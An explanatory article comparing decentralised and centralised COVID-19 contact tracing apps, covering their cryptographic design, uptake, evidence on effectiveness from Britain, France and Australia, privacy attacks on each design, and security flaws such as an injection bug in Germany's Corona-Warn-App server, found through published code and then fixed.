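# COVID-19 contact tracing apps: what open code, decentralised design and independent review did for uptake, error detection and trust, and what this means for AI

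## How the apps worked and what could be disclosed about them

A contact tracing app records nearby phones, usually by Bluetooth short-range radio, and warns its user if one of them belonged to someone who later tested positive for COVID-19. Governments around the world released such apps in 2020 and 2021 to speed up contact tracing, which health staff had always done by asking infected people whom they had met and then calling those contacts. According to *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020), interviews could not keep up with the epidemic because each one takes a trained person a long time and nobody can name the strangers who sat near them on a train. Delay let the virus spread, because roughly half of all transmission happened in the two or three days before the infected person had symptoms.

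The apps did much the same job, but governments differed in how much they disclosed about them. *The evolving ecosystem of COVID-19 contact tracing applications* (Levy and Stewart, 2021) catalogued 152 apps from 77 countries. Governments had developed or backed 110 of them, and only 28% of those had open code, meaning source code that anyone may read. The apps also differed in where they stored contact data and in who examined them. They therefore offer evidence on whether public scrutiny of an algorithm running on millions of phones helps outsiders find errors in time to matter and leads people to trust and use the system more. This evidence comes from comparisons rather than experiments, and countries with open apps differed from the others in many other ways.

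### One encounter in a decentralised app

In a decentralised design, contact records stay on each phone, and the phone itself determines whether to warn its user. Most apps of this kind ran on the Apple-Google framework, exposure notification software that the two companies built into iPhones and Android phones in 2020. Suppose Anna and Ben, two strangers who both run such an app, sit a metre apart on a train.

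Each day Ben's phone generates a random 16-byte number, the daily key, and it stores the keys of the last 14 days. From the daily key the phone computes the identifiers that it will broadcast. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out two steps, which in simplified form are:

- identifier key = HKDF(daily key, "EN-RPIK")
- identifier = AES-128(identifier key, number of the current ten-minute interval)

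HKDF is a standard function for turning one secret into another, "EN-RPIK" is a fixed label, and AES-128 is a standard cipher. A day has 144 ten-minute intervals. Anyone who has the daily key can reproduce all of that day's identifiers, but someone who has only collected identifiers cannot recover the key or tell that two of them came from the same phone.

Ben's phone broadcasts its current identifier about four times a second. Under Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020), the identifier changes roughly every 15 minutes, at the same moment as the phone's Bluetooth address, so that an eavesdropper cannot use one to link successive values of the other. The phone also sends its transmission power in encrypted form. Anna's phone scans at least every five minutes and stores each identifier it receives with the time and signal strength. Anna's phone broadcasts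 its own identifiers in the same way. Neither phone records their location.

Three days later Ben tests positive. The health authority gives him a way to prove this to the app, typically a one-time code, because otherwise anyone could set off false warnings. Apple and Google left this step to each country. In Germany's Corona-Warn-App, the user scanned a QR code at the test centre, the app fetched the result, and a positive result entitled the user to a number that allowed one upload (Morio, Esiyok and colleagues, 2022, *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*). If Ben consents, his phone uploads his daily keys for the days when he could have infected others, and the server adds them to a list that all phones download. The server receives no information about whom he met, and the keys of people who never test positive never leave their phones.

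Anna's phone downloads the list and, for each key, computes the 144 identifiers for that key's day. A fortnight of Ben's keys takes up 224 bytes and expands into 2,016 identifiers. The phone compares these with the identifiers it has stored, and accepts a match if the scan took place within two hours of the time the identifier was due. Once it finds a match, it can decrypt the transmission power and compare it with the received signal strength to get a rough estimate of distance. It then computes a risk score from the length of the encounter, the estimated distance and Ben's infectiousness. If the score reaches the risk threshold, the phone warns Anna without naming Ben.

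### What changes in a centralised app

In a centralised design, a public authority's server receives contact records and works out whom to warn. The names "centralised" and "decentralised" are slightly misleading, because both designs need a server and both keep records on users' phones until somebody tests positive. The designs differ in what an infected user uploads and where the calculation takes place.

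France's StopCovid was centralised and used a protocol called ROBERT. On the same train journey, Ben's phone would already have registered with the French server, which assigned it a permanent identifier and stored an encryption key for it. The server also generated the phone's changing identifiers and sent them in batches. The phones exchanged these identifiers over Bluetooth much as before. After a positive test, Ben's phone uploaded the identifiers it had collected from other phones, including Anna's, whereas under the Apple-Google framework it would have uploaded only his own keys. The server held everyone's encryption keys, so it could decrypt Anna's identifier, find her permanent one and add the encounter to her risk score. Her phone queried the server regularly, and the response showed only whether her exposure had passed the threshold.

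Singapore's TraceTogether gave officials more information. Users registered a mobile number, and their phones kept encrypted records of encounters for 21 days. According to *Launch of New App for Contact Tracing* (2020), a factsheet from the government's Smart Nation group (SNDGG), once a user agreed to upload these records, the health ministry would decrypt them and obtain the numbers of the user's close contacts. Contact tracers then contacted those people directly.

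Researchers argued bitterly over which design was safer. Troncoso and colleagues objected that the operator of a centralised server could work out who had met whom as more infected users uploaded their records. The design also affects what outsiders can examine. A decentralised app calculates risk on the user's own device, whereas StopCovid calculated it on a government server that the public could not inspect.

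### The layers of a system, and what "open source" covered

The warning on Anna's phone depended on much more than the app she installed. An outsider would have to check six layers to know whether the system did what its makers promised.

- The app's code. This is the part that national developers wrote for the phone: the screens, the consent requests, the upload and, in centralised apps, the Bluetooth exchange too. GovTech, the agency that built Singapore's app, writes in GovTech's *TraceTogether* that it put the app's open code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, "to provide transparency on data usage".
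- The server's code. The server checks upload codes and distributes keys, and in a centralised design it also calculates the risk. France published code for this layer. Morio and colleagues read it to fill a gap in ROBERT's specification, which left open how an infected user should prove a positive test.
- The settings. Operators choose numbers such as the risk threshold, and they can often change them without touching the code or releasing a new version of the app. In the French code Morio and colleagues found upload codes that expired after 60 minutes and others that lasted eight days, but these were defaults, and the operators could have set different values.
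- The phone maker's software. In most decentralised apps the Apple-Google framework did the broadcasting, the recording and the matching. It was part of the phone's operating system, so no health ministry could publish it. The companies' specifications state how the software should behave, which is not the same as showing the software.
- The program actually distributed. People install a compiled file from an app store, and published source code is no proof of what that file contains. A reproducible build, a way of compiling software that lets outsiders confirm that the distributed program came from the published code, closes this gap for an app. It does not close it for a server, because outsiders never receive the program that runs there. Morio and colleagues pointed out that they could not be sure the French server ran the code they had read.
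- The organisation that runs it. Officials issue the upload codes, administer the server and decide who may see its records. The Apple-Google rules, for instance, forbid a server to retain data about the phones that upload keys once it has added the keys to the list. Only someone with access to the server and its administrators could check that they complied.

When a government described its app as open source, it usually meant the app's code and often the server's, but seldom more. Switzerland went further than most. In *Regarding the Public Security Test (PST) of the SwissCovid Proximity Tracing System*, its National Cyber Security Centre invited the public to attack the system before its release and said that "all components are open source". That applied only to the parts the Swiss authorities had built. SwissCovid also depended on the Apple-Google framework, and the centre put every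 service outside the Swiss system off limits to testers.

Swiss law also covered the program distributed to users. During the pandemic, parliament added an article to the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on Controlling Communicable Human Diseases* (2012) that required the source code of all components to be public and the programs to be demonstrably built from it. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on the Proximity Tracing System for the Sars-CoV-2 coronavirus* (2020) at least named who was responsible for the last layer. The Federal Office of Public Health ran both the server for the keys and the system that issued upload codes.

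Designers can also disclose a plan before there is any code to read. Troncoso and colleagues put the first version of their design online on 3 April 2020 and invited comments on GitHub. They added a second variant on 7 April, and by 10 April they had corrected an error in it that a reader had reported. They only had to change a few lines of text, whereas fixing the same error in a released app would have required an update on every phone.

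### From installing an app to acting on a warning

Whether openness made an app successful depends on how success is measured. Uptake is the share of a population that installed an app, and active use is the share that kept it running. Infected users then have to report their positive tests, and the people warned have to act on the warnings. Officials often quoted downloads, the largest of these numbers. The European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps* puts downloads across Europe at about 206 million by July 2022, and active users at "tens of millions".

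Finland has unusually complete figures for the later stages. In *Evaluation of the Finnish Exposure Notification App “Koronavilkku”*, Kitowska, Pihlajamäki and colleagues (2026) counted a phone as active if it contacted the server at least once a day. By that measure, 45% of the population used Koronavilkku at its peak in spring 2021, and less than 30% in early 2022. To report an infection, users needed a code from health staff, who at first issued all codes by hand. Staff issued 94,280 codes over the app's lifetime, and users entered 64,642 (69%).

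Users were fairly willing to report once they had a code, but many never received one. In an April 2022 survey, close to 70% of the 881 users who had tested positive said they had not received a code. By then, many people tested themselves at home and few qualified for a code, so the share without one may have been lower in the app's first year. Even so, the result points to a fault that nobody could have found by reading the app's source code, because it lay in the clinics and in the separate system that staff had to use.

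The same survey covered 644 people who had received a warning. Most followed the advice at least part of the time, but 34% did not avoid errands at all and 16% did nothing to avoid social contact. People reported their own behaviour, so they probably followed the advice less than these figures suggest.

Losses at each stage multiply. In *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2* (2023), Masel, Petrie and colleagues, several of whom had worked on such apps, listed six conditions for a warning to prevent an infection. The infected person and the contact must both have the app, the app must rate their encounter as risky, the diagnosis must come in time, the warnings must go out quickly, and the contact must then change their behaviour. If each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the app cuts transmission by 0.8⁶, or 26%. If each holds 40% of the time, the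 cut is 0.4%. Uptake counts twice because both people need the app. Even at Finland's peak of 45% active use, both people would have been running it in only about 20% of encounters if users had mixed at random. Users tend to know other users, which raises the figure somewhat.

Trust is what people believe about a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. The Swiss centre intended its public test to address both, "to validate the security and to build trust". But one can change without the other. An engineer who quietly repairs a flaw makes an app more trustworthy without any user noticing. A minister who announces that experts have approved the app may raise trust even if the experts looked at very little.

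Masel and colleagues judged from earlier surveys that trust in government predicted uptake more strongly and consistently than privacy did. They also suspected, though this remains a conjecture, that decentralised designs could lower trust because few people understand them, whereas checking in at a venue by QR code is plainly the same as writing down one's name and number. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), a review of evidence from 34 countries, likewise found that acceptance depended on trust in governments and institutions, and on trust that the apps worked. It could not establish how the apps' technical properties had affected uptake.

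### From the first releases to the closures

Singapore's government released TraceTogether on 20 March 2020, according to *Launch Of New App For Contact Tracing* (2020), a statement on the site of its digital ministry, MDDI. Apple and Google published draft specifications for their framework in April. France released StopCovid on 2 June, and Germany followed in mid-June with the Corona-Warn-App, whose development anyone could watch on GitHub, according to *Discrimination and technology-based disease control*. Finland's app came out on 31 August. The decentralised NHS COVID-19 app came out in England and Wales on 24 September, according to *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*.

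Levy and Stewart found that by then most new apps used the Apple-Google framework, though mainly in Europe and North America. Cullen International's *COVID-19* (2020) surveyed European apps that November and found that only France and Bulgaria still had centralised ones. The same month, the first six countries began to exchange keys through a European gateway, so that an app could warn its user about an encounter abroad. The gateway connected 19 countries at its height in autumn 2021.

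Countries began to leave it at the end of that year, as the epidemic eased or temporary laws expired, and the last had left by February 2023. Finland shut down its app on 1 June 2022, and Japan shut down COCOA late the same year. The NHS app closed on 27 April 2023, as *NHS COVID-19 app statistics* (2023) records.

Two Japanese universities compiled the first worldwide record of these closures and announced the results in Kitami Institute of Technology's *接触確認アプリ COCOA は、終了すべきだったのか* (2025), a release on whether Japan should have closed COCOA. The researchers identified 184 apps in 158 countries and territories and found that 45.7% had closed. They sorted the causes into policy changes, privacy concerns, technical limits, users' trust and acceptance, and the state of the epidemic. Apps outside the Apple-Google framework tended to close earlier, because of privacy or technical problems. The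 true share of closures may well be higher, because the researchers could not find out whether many of the apps were still in operation.

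## Decentralised storage: what it protected and what it made hard to measure

European researchers' dispute over storage began within a single project, PEPP-PT (Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing). They announced it on 1 April 2020, and it was meant to include both centralised and decentralised designs. The decentralised design was DP-3T, proposed by Troncoso and colleagues, and the Apple-Google framework closely resembles it. According to *Centralized or Decentralized?* (Vaudenay, 2020), the DP-3T team soon left, complaining that PEPP-PT was not transparent, and campaigned against centralised designs on social media. Under this pressure, the remaining teams published two centralised designs, ROBERT on 18 April, which France adopted, and NTK the next day.

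The DP-3T team had published its plans early, so critics could examine them at once. On 8 April, Vaudenay (2020) warned in *Analysis of DP3T* that outsiders might identify sick people who reported their infection. Vaudenay was a cryptographer at EPFL in Lausanne, where Troncoso also worked. Critics could not yet examine a centralised European design in the same way because its developers had released no documents, so DP-3T was criticised first.

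### Which attacks each design allowed

Supporters of DP-3T feared surveillance by the state. ROBERT's rules forbade the authority to store names or phone numbers with users' permanent identifiers, but a corrupt authority could have recorded them at registration. Whoever held the server's decryption keys could then track every registered user with Bluetooth receivers. *SpreadMeNot* (2020), a proposal for a rival protocol, pointed out the same danger in PEPP-PT. Supporters also feared that the server's operator would assemble a "social graph", a map of who had met whom.

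DW's *Germany U-turns on coronavirus app* (2020) reported that hundreds of scientists had signed an open letter warning of mass surveillance. They wanted governments to reject any design that allowed officials to reconstruct surveillance information about the population. They also asked for every component, including those supplied by companies, to be open to public analysis.

Vaudenay thought the claim about the social graph was exaggerated. Under ROBERT, a phone sends each collected identifier separately and through an anonymous channel, so the server should learn only which permanent identifiers belong to people at risk. An operator that defeated this anonymity would learn the contacts of infected users, but nothing about people who had never met an infected user. France's data protection authority, CNIL, had approved ROBERT.

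A decentralised design has a different weak point, the list of infected users' keys that every phone downloads. Suppose Ben, the infected passenger on the train, had spent a night in a hotel with a Bluetooth receiver at its front desk. The hotel could store his identifier next to his name when he checked in. Once Ben uploaded his keys, the hotel could recompute his identifiers, find the match and learn that he had COVID-19. Nobody would notice, because the hotel only had to download a public list. A shop could do the same with customers who show a loyalty card, and so could a neighbour with a modified app. Vaudenay also described a working demonstration that paired a receiver with a surveillance camera.

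DP-3T's second variant split each identifier into pieces to make it hard for a distant eavesdropper to collect enough of them. Vaudenay doubted that a determined eavesdropper with a good antenna would do worse than an ordinary phone nearby. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), an early survey, likewise judged that DP-3T favoured the privacy of contacts over that of infected users. *Towards Defeating Mass Surveillance* notes that almost all of DP-3T's vulnerabilities also apply, at least in part, to apps built on the Apple-Google framework. After Switzerland released its app, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2020) wrote in *Lessons from SwissCovid* that people who report an infection "essentially go public".

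Attackers could also try to identify infected people in a centralised system. They could register a dummy account, switch it on only near one person and wait for a warning. But every account must register with the server, which gives the operator a chance to limit or audit dummy accounts.

Decentralised storage carries a further risk because the phone keeps its keys for about two weeks, whereas a phone in a centralised system deletes each of its own identifiers after broadcasting it. Vaudenay suggested that if a receiver had picked up an identifier during a burglary, police could search suspects' phones for the matching key. Neither design fully prevented false warnings, because an attacker could record an identifier in one place and rebroadcast it in another.

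Vaudenay concluded that centralised designs endangered the anonymity of all users, above all against a malicious authority, while decentralised ones endangered the anonymity of infected people against anyone. He declined to rank them overall, but found decentralised designs clearly better at protecting people against tracking. To exploit a centralised system, someone has to corrupt or break into a guarded server, but can then expose every user. The hotel's trick is much easier, but reaches only guests who later report an infection. Which is worse depends largely on how far people trust their government, and Singapore's police later obtained TraceTogether data.

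### What health authorities stood to lose

Central records would have been more useful to the teams who phoned contacts and knocked on doors, according to South China Morning Post's *Germany flips to Apple-Google approach on smartphone contact tracing for coronavirus*. Epidemiologists can also use such records to count an infected person's contacts, see which of them fell ill and adjust the risk threshold accordingly. In a purely decentralised system, the server does not even receive the number of warnings.

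*Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020), a survey of the competing designs, lists helping epidemiologists analyse the spread of the virus as one of the DP-3T team's main objectives. DP-3T let users volunteer data for research, but NTK's designers objected that this would disclose part of the social graph too.

### How Apple's restrictions decided the matter

Apple's Bluetooth restrictions, as well as the merits of each design, influenced how governments chose between centralised and decentralised storage. MacRumors' *France Wants Apple to Lift iPhone Bluetooth Restrictions* (2020) explained that an ordinary iPhone app could use Bluetooth for contact tracing only while the phone was unlocked and the app was open. Apple had imposed this limit to protect privacy, and it applied to apps that would move the data off the phone. It severely hampered contact tracing apps, because people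 on a train keep their phones in their pockets or use them for something else.

France asked Apple to lift the restriction. French officials said Apple refused, and they accused the company of undermining the country's effort against the virus (Kar-Gupta and Rose, 2020, *France accuses Apple of refusing help with 'StopCovid' app*). The restriction did not affect the Apple-Google framework, which was part of the operating system, but the companies had built that framework for decentralised apps. A government therefore could not have both central contact records and reliable detection on iPhones.

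Germany was the first to change course, switching to a decentralised design by Sunday 26 April 2020 after its government had still backed PEPP-PT on the Friday. DW attributed the change to pressure over privacy, and reported that Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute leading the German work, learned on the Saturday that it was no longer part of the project. A senior government source told Reuters, as relayed by MacTech (2020), that there was no alternative because PEPP-PT needed Apple to change the iPhone's settings and Apple refused. Both pressures peaked in the same week, so their effects are hard to separate.

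In Britain the technical reason is better documented. The National Health Service (NHS) had built a centralised app and trialled it on the Isle of Wight. Field tests found that it detected 4% of contacts on iPhones and 75% on Android phones, while the Apple-Google software detected 99%, according to PoliticsHome's *NHS coronavirus app to be scrapped after only detecting 4% of contacts*. On 18 June ministers dropped the app, and with it a model that The Independent noted was intended to give the health service greater access to patient data. They turned to the Apple-Google software, but the UK government's *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced* said that it did not yet estimate distance in the way required.

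### The French and Australian results

France kept its centralised design. Three weeks after StopCovid's release in June, people had downloaded it 1.9 million times, equal to less than 3% of the population. By then, 68 users had reported a positive test and the app had warned 14 people, according to Bloomberg's *France's Virus App Has a Slow Start, With Just 14 Notifications*. Reuters' *French contact-tracing "StopCovid" app uninstalled by 1 out of 4 users* reported that the digital minister, Cédric O, said he was surprised by the number but thought it might be "logical".

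The minister may have been largely right. In late 2020, roughly 28% of the population of England and Wales used the decentralised app there, and it sent about 3.2 warnings for each user who tested positive. If warnings per case rise in proportion to uptake, an app with a tenth of that uptake should send about 0.32 per case, or about 22 for 68 cases. The French app sent 14, which is not far below that, and many people who downloaded it had already removed it. The comparison is rough because the two apps used different risk thresholds and the countries had different restrictions.

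The epidemic was also at a low point in France that June. According to an official report on the site Vie publique, when the epidemic returned in the autumn, the number of users had hardly changed, but they were reporting 60 times as many positive tests as in early July. The app was sending as many warnings in a day as it had in all of June and July.

Detection or the risk threshold may still have been flawed. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, citing ministry figures, that the 68 infected users had met 205 people with the app, only 14 of whom received a warning. The ministry planned field checks to find out whether that proportion was reasonable. It could compare the two numbers because its server had both.

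Australia's COVIDSafe, another centralised app, underwent a much more thorough test. *Effectiveness of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales, Australia* (Vogt, Haire and colleagues, 2021; published in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2022) compared the app's results with those of the state's contact tracers from May to November 2020. It covered 619 people over 12 who had caught the virus in Australia. COVIDSafe did not warn contacts itself. When an infected user consented, the phone uploaded its records, and a filter picked out encounters that roughly met the official definition of a close contact, such as 15 minutes face to face. Health staff then checked each suggestion against interviews and venues' attendance lists before they phoned anyone.

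The numbers shrank at every step:

- Of the 619 infected people, 137 (22%) had used the app, and staff looked at the data of 92.
- The app had recorded no contacts at all for 60 of those 92. For the other 32 it suggested 205 contacts.
- Staff judged 79 of the 205 (39%) to be true close contacts. The rest included neighbours in blocks of flats and people waiting in separate cars at drive-through test sites.
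- Interviews had already turned up 62 of the 79. The remaining 17 came from four infected people, and all 17 completed their quarantine without becoming cases.

Over the same period, the tracers found more than 25,300 close contacts by hand. Vogt and colleagues also estimated how many contacts the app missed, but this estimate is weaker because nobody had recorded which contacts used the app. They assumed that 22% did, the same share as among infected people. On that assumption, the app should have found 236 of the close contacts known to tracers between August and early November, but it found 35 (15%).

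### Storage or phones?

Where contact records are stored does not affect whether one phone detects another. The British field tests give the best evidence on this, because the same centralised app found 4% of contacts on iPhones and 75% on Android phones, a gap that storage cannot explain. Storage did matter indirectly, since Apple made its solution available only to governments that gave up central records. Health staff interviewed by Vogt and colleagues suspected the same fault in COVIDSafe, which they said missed many contacts on iPhones and worked badly in the background. Singapore's TraceTogether did worse still. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* reports that 18 doctors carried it for ten days in a hospital trial in May 2020 and that it correctly identified none of their contacts.

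Other causes of the Australian result had little to do with Apple. Fewer than a quarter of infected people used the app. Bluetooth passes through walls, which produced many of the false suggestions and would also affect a decentralised app. Staff could check the suggestions only because the records were stored centrally. These checks spared many people a needless fortnight in quarantine, but they took time. Poletto and Boëlle (2022), in *Learning from the initial deployment of digital contact tracing apps*, thought that this delay probably undermined the app's main advantage, its speed.

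Poletto and Boëlle also warned against comparing countries directly. Tracers in New South Wales had few cases and found over 40 close contacts for each, whereas those in the United Kingdom found fewer than two. An app therefore had far less to add in Australia. The Australian study is strong evidence that COVIDSafe contributed almost nothing there, but much weaker evidence about centralised storage in general.

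### Evaluating an app without contact records

Vogt and colleagues could count COVIDSafe's misses and false alarms because staff saw whom the app had suggested as contacts. If a decentralised app had warned 126 people by mistake, no official would have known who they were. Researchers were still able to evaluate the decentralised NHS COVID-19 app, which replaced an earlier NHS app that was abandoned, because its makers had added a limited form of reporting.

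Each active phone sent one small packet of data a day to an NHS server. The packet included the user's postcode district and whether the app had recently told the user to isolate or recorded a positive test, but no names or contacts. The server could not link packets sent by the same phone on different days. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, approved the data fields and published a list of them. Each app also requested permission from a central server before it displayed a warning, so the server could count warnings.

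Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, used these data for the period from the launch in September 2020 to the end of December. Users received about 1.7 million warnings. The researchers first wanted to know how many of the people warned were infected, but without linked packets they could not follow anyone from a warning to a test. They worked from daily totals instead:

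- expected positive tests among recently warned users on day *t* = *p* × Σ *N*(*s*) *f*(*t* − *s*)

Here *N*(*s*) is the number of people warned on an earlier day *s*, *f* is the probability that a positive test follows after a given delay, and *p* is the unknown share of warned people who will test positive. A *p* of 6% best matched the observed totals. Among close contacts found by manual tracing, a similar share, 6.9%, tested positive. This suggests that the app was identifying people at real risk.

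To estimate how many cases the app prevented, they multiplied five quantities:

- cases averted = warnings × share infected × share of transmission still preventable × adherence to quarantine × size of the chain of later infections

The estimate was 284,000 averted cases, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. Adherence to quarantine was the hardest quantity to estimate. In one set of surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while other surveys found adherence above 80%. Wymant and colleagues assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of the transmission it could have prevented. The estimate depends just as much on onward transmission. Six per cent of 1.7 million notifications is about 100,000 infected people, so the estimate implies nearly three averted cases for each of them, many of which would have occurred further down the chain of transmission.

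Their second method compared each local authority with neighbouring ones that had had similar case numbers before the launch, without using data on warnings. It adjusted for poverty, local income and how rural the area was. Each additional percentage point of app users was associated with 2.3% fewer cases, which implied 594,000 cases averted (317,000 to 914,000). Places with many app users may have been more cautious anyway, so the researchers checked whether later app use was linked to case numbers from before the app existed. It was in the raw data, but the link disappeared once they compared only areas with similar earlier case numbers. This is reassuring, though areas may still have diverged in the autumn for other reasons.

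Kendall (2021), one of the co-authors, explains in a note, *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*, that the privacy-preserving design left the team with "very little data to work with". England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases in those months, so the combined range is equivalent to about 5% to 48% more cases without the app.

A change of settings on 29 October 2020 provided a further check on the app's effect. A new version lowered the risk threshold, and warnings per infected user rose 2.9-fold. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, point out that the estimated effect then grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, as it should if the app was the cause. The 2.8 comes from the model, in which more warnings automatically avert more cases, so only the 2.4, which comes from the comparison of neighbouring areas, is independent evidence.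 However, another version of that comparison, which matched areas in pairs, found a slightly larger effect before the change than after it. The evidence therefore supports the app's effectiveness but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

Kendall and colleagues extended the modelling to the app's whole first year and estimated that it averted about one million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths. They could not repeat the comparison of neighbouring areas, because people were travelling more and immunity varied between areas. Both estimates therefore depend on the model, including its assumption that a warning cut users' risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant arrived and 40% afterwards. The evidence that warnings were accurate is firmer. On every day they examined, recently warned users had at least 2.4 times the odds of reporting a positive test compared with other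 users, and in May 2021 the odds ratio reached 77.

Even basic counts remained uncertain. Before December 2020, the server sometimes lost packets or received them twice. Wymant and colleagues estimated that there were 16.5 million regular users, but the count settled at about 13.5 million after an update fixed the fault. They also estimated that 72% of users who tested positive agreed to warn their contacts, whereas the later study estimated between 40% and 55%.

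Researchers elsewhere had less data to work with. For *Using Venn Diagrams to Evaluate Digital Contact Tracing*, Daniore, Nittas and colleagues (2021) asked members of a survey panel in Switzerland how they had responded to warnings. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* adapted the British approach to sparser data and estimated that the app had averted at most 10,894 infections in six provinces between March and July 2021.

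The British studies were not strictly independent reviews. Three co-authors of the first study belonged to the app's data team, another was its lead scientist, and most of the rest had advised the health department, which ran the app and controlled the data. *Nature*'s referees examined the paper before publication. The team also published its analysis code on GitHub, but anyone who wants to rerun the code on the detailed data must apply for access.

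## What outsiders found in published and unpublished code

Outsiders need an app's program, not data about its users, to look for security faults. *COVID-19 Technology in the EU* (Aszodi, Galaski and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 26 member states plus England and Wales for the campaign group Liberties, found that many governments published their code only months after launch and some never did.

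Poland's digital ministry published its contact tracing app's code from the start, so programmers could object while the design was still changing. After several controversies, the ministry replaced a centralised version with one built on the Apple-Google framework. The same ministry withheld the code of its quarantine app, which was compulsory for people in quarantine and checked their location and faces. Ireland's health service released its contact tracing app's code on 26 June 2020, 11 days before launch. Italy's government published its app's code after privacy experts wrote an open letter complaining of secrecy.

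Spain's release was much less useful. Its app, Radar COVID, was already running in at least eight of the 17 regions when more than 200 researchers asked for the code in early September 2020. The government published it on 9 September, but reviewers found it was a trial version, not the one millions of people were using. The developers had also obfuscated the code, scrambling it to make it hard to read.

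A privacy flaw in Radar COVID, the Spanish app, came to light in October. Most European apps sent dummy uploads so that real infection reports did not stand out, but Radar COVID sent none. Anyone who could watch the traffic between phone and server, such as an internet provider, could therefore pick out infected users without decrypting anything. According to Aszodi and colleagues, the fix took longer than the government had announced.

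### The flaw in the German server

Germany published the code of both its app and its server, and the most serious known flaw was in the server. GitHub, which hosted the code, has a security team that searches open projects with automated queries. One query looks for places where text from an outsider reaches a function that may execute it. GitHub's *Securing the fight against COVID-19 through open source* describes how this query flagged the Corona-Warn-App server in October 2020.

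The fault was an injection flaw, in which a program treats data it has received as instructions. It worked as follows:

1. A phone uploaded its daily keys along with the user's country of origin and the countries visited.
2. The server compared each country with a list of supported countries.
3. If a country was not on the list, the server composed an error message that repeated the text it had received.
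4. The software that composed these messages treated them as templates. It executed any expression enclosed in certain symbols and inserted the result.

An attacker could send a small program in place of a country's name, and the server would run it before checking that the upload came with a valid code from a positive test. The attacker therefore needed neither a test nor an account.

GitHub Security Lab credits Alvaro Muñoz with the discovery in its advisory. According to the advisory, the attacker's commands would have had the same privileges as the service that received uploads. To confirm this, the team set up its own copy of the server and extracted the database credentials from it. The team did not attack the live server, which may have had further protection.

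The flaw did not affect the phones, and the database held infected users' keys but not their names. The greater danger was probably to the warnings, because an intruder able to change the database might have deleted keys or added false ones. GitHub mentioned a risk to the integrity of Germany's response but gave no details.

GitHub reported the flaw on 21 October to SAP, which had developed the system with Deutsche Telekom. The developers corrected the public code on 23 October and the live server on 27 October. Their first repair left the user's text out of the two error messages. On 1 November they stopped the server from executing expressions in any such message, which guards against similar mistakes. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, tested the repair, and SAP relayed the agency's approval on 9 November. GitHub sells scanning tools, so it had an interest in publicising the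 case, but its advisory reproduces the faulty code, so readers can check the account.

Independent experts had already read the German code. Aszodi and colleagues report that these experts, who included the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association usually very sceptical of government software, found no significant security or privacy risks. They may well have been right about the version they read. Belgium's developers copied the German code for their own app before the faulty lines were added, so their copy did not have the flaw. A review at launch cannot cover code that developers add later, but an automated query can run again after every change.

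### COVIDSafe, StopCovid and Aarogya Setu

Australia released COVIDSafe in late April 2020. Security agencies, academics and industry specialists reviewed its code before the release, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *DTA publicly releases COVIDSafe application source code* (2020). The agency published the app's code on 8 May but withheld the server's.

Outsiders had reported two serious faults by then. Vanessa Teague, a cryptographer, told Gizmodo Australia that researchers had already decompiled the app, which means turning the distributed program back into readable code. Mussared and McMurtry (2020), in *The COVIDSafe App*, give the dates and the finders:

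- On 27 April, Chris Culnane, Eleanor McMurtry, Robert Merkel and Teague described a fault in how iPhones changed their identifiers. An eavesdropper could recognise the same phone again, and the phones went on using expired identifiers, which the server would reject. The fault therefore harmed both privacy and contact tracing.
- On 5 May, Alwen Tiu and Jim Mussared reported that an attacker could track a phone over a long period, even after its owner had deleted the app.

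Teague thought researchers would learn nothing new from the published app code. Mussared told Gizmodo Australia that it was of some use because it allowed a direct comparison with the code of Singapore's TraceTogether. On 21 May, 13 days after the release, he and two others reported the root cause of the iPhone fault and suggested a fix. The published code probably made this easier.

Researchers found it harder to report faults than to find them. Mussared told Gizmodo Australia that Singapore's team had confirmed one problem within an hour, but that he still had no official way to report problems to the Australian team. The agency offered an email address. It also made its GitHub pages read-only, so developers had to post their suggested fixes in separate public copies, according to Information Age. Sadler reported in *COVIDSafe code released, but developers unhappy* that some developers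 complained that the agency had blocked feedback and that the app was not properly open source.

Their complaint matches a distinction Louw (2023) draws in *Digital Public Health Solutions in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* between whether code is public, whether outsiders can comment on it or contribute, and whether the licence lets them adapt it. The German and Japanese apps met all three conditions. The Australian agency let people read the code but gave them little chance to take part.

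On 25 May, Mussared and McMurtry listed seven unresolved problems, including both early faults. The app also revealed a phone's model and name to any device in range, and its identifiers lasted two hours, compared with 15 minutes in Singapore. It reportedly interfered with the Bluetooth connections of glucose monitors, causing people with diabetes to miss alarms. Some of the seven were objections to the design rather than programming errors, and one was the missing server code.

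The app stored all encounters, which were filtered only after an upload, but many users thought it stored only those of at least 15 minutes within 1.5 metres.

France had a similar dispute in June 2020. Gaëtan Leurent, a cryptographer at the public research institute Inria, found that StopCovid uploaded all the contacts it had recorded, although the government had announced that it would upload only those within a metre for at least 15 minutes. A later version filtered the contacts on the phone. Unlike the German server, which malfunctioned, the French and Australian apps did what they were programmed to do, but this differed from what people had been led to expect. An automated search for programming errors would have missed such a difference, because finding it requires someone to compare the code with what the public was told.

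In India, outsiders found faults in Aarogya Setu before its code was public. New America's *Digital Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) reports that the app had numerous security bugs even though a well-known technology company had reviewed it, and that these bugs put pressure on the authorities to publish the code. New America, which promotes open software for governments, gives no details of the bugs, so readers cannot judge how serious they were. Publishing code after launch also does not show that it matches the app on people's phones, and in Spain it did not match.

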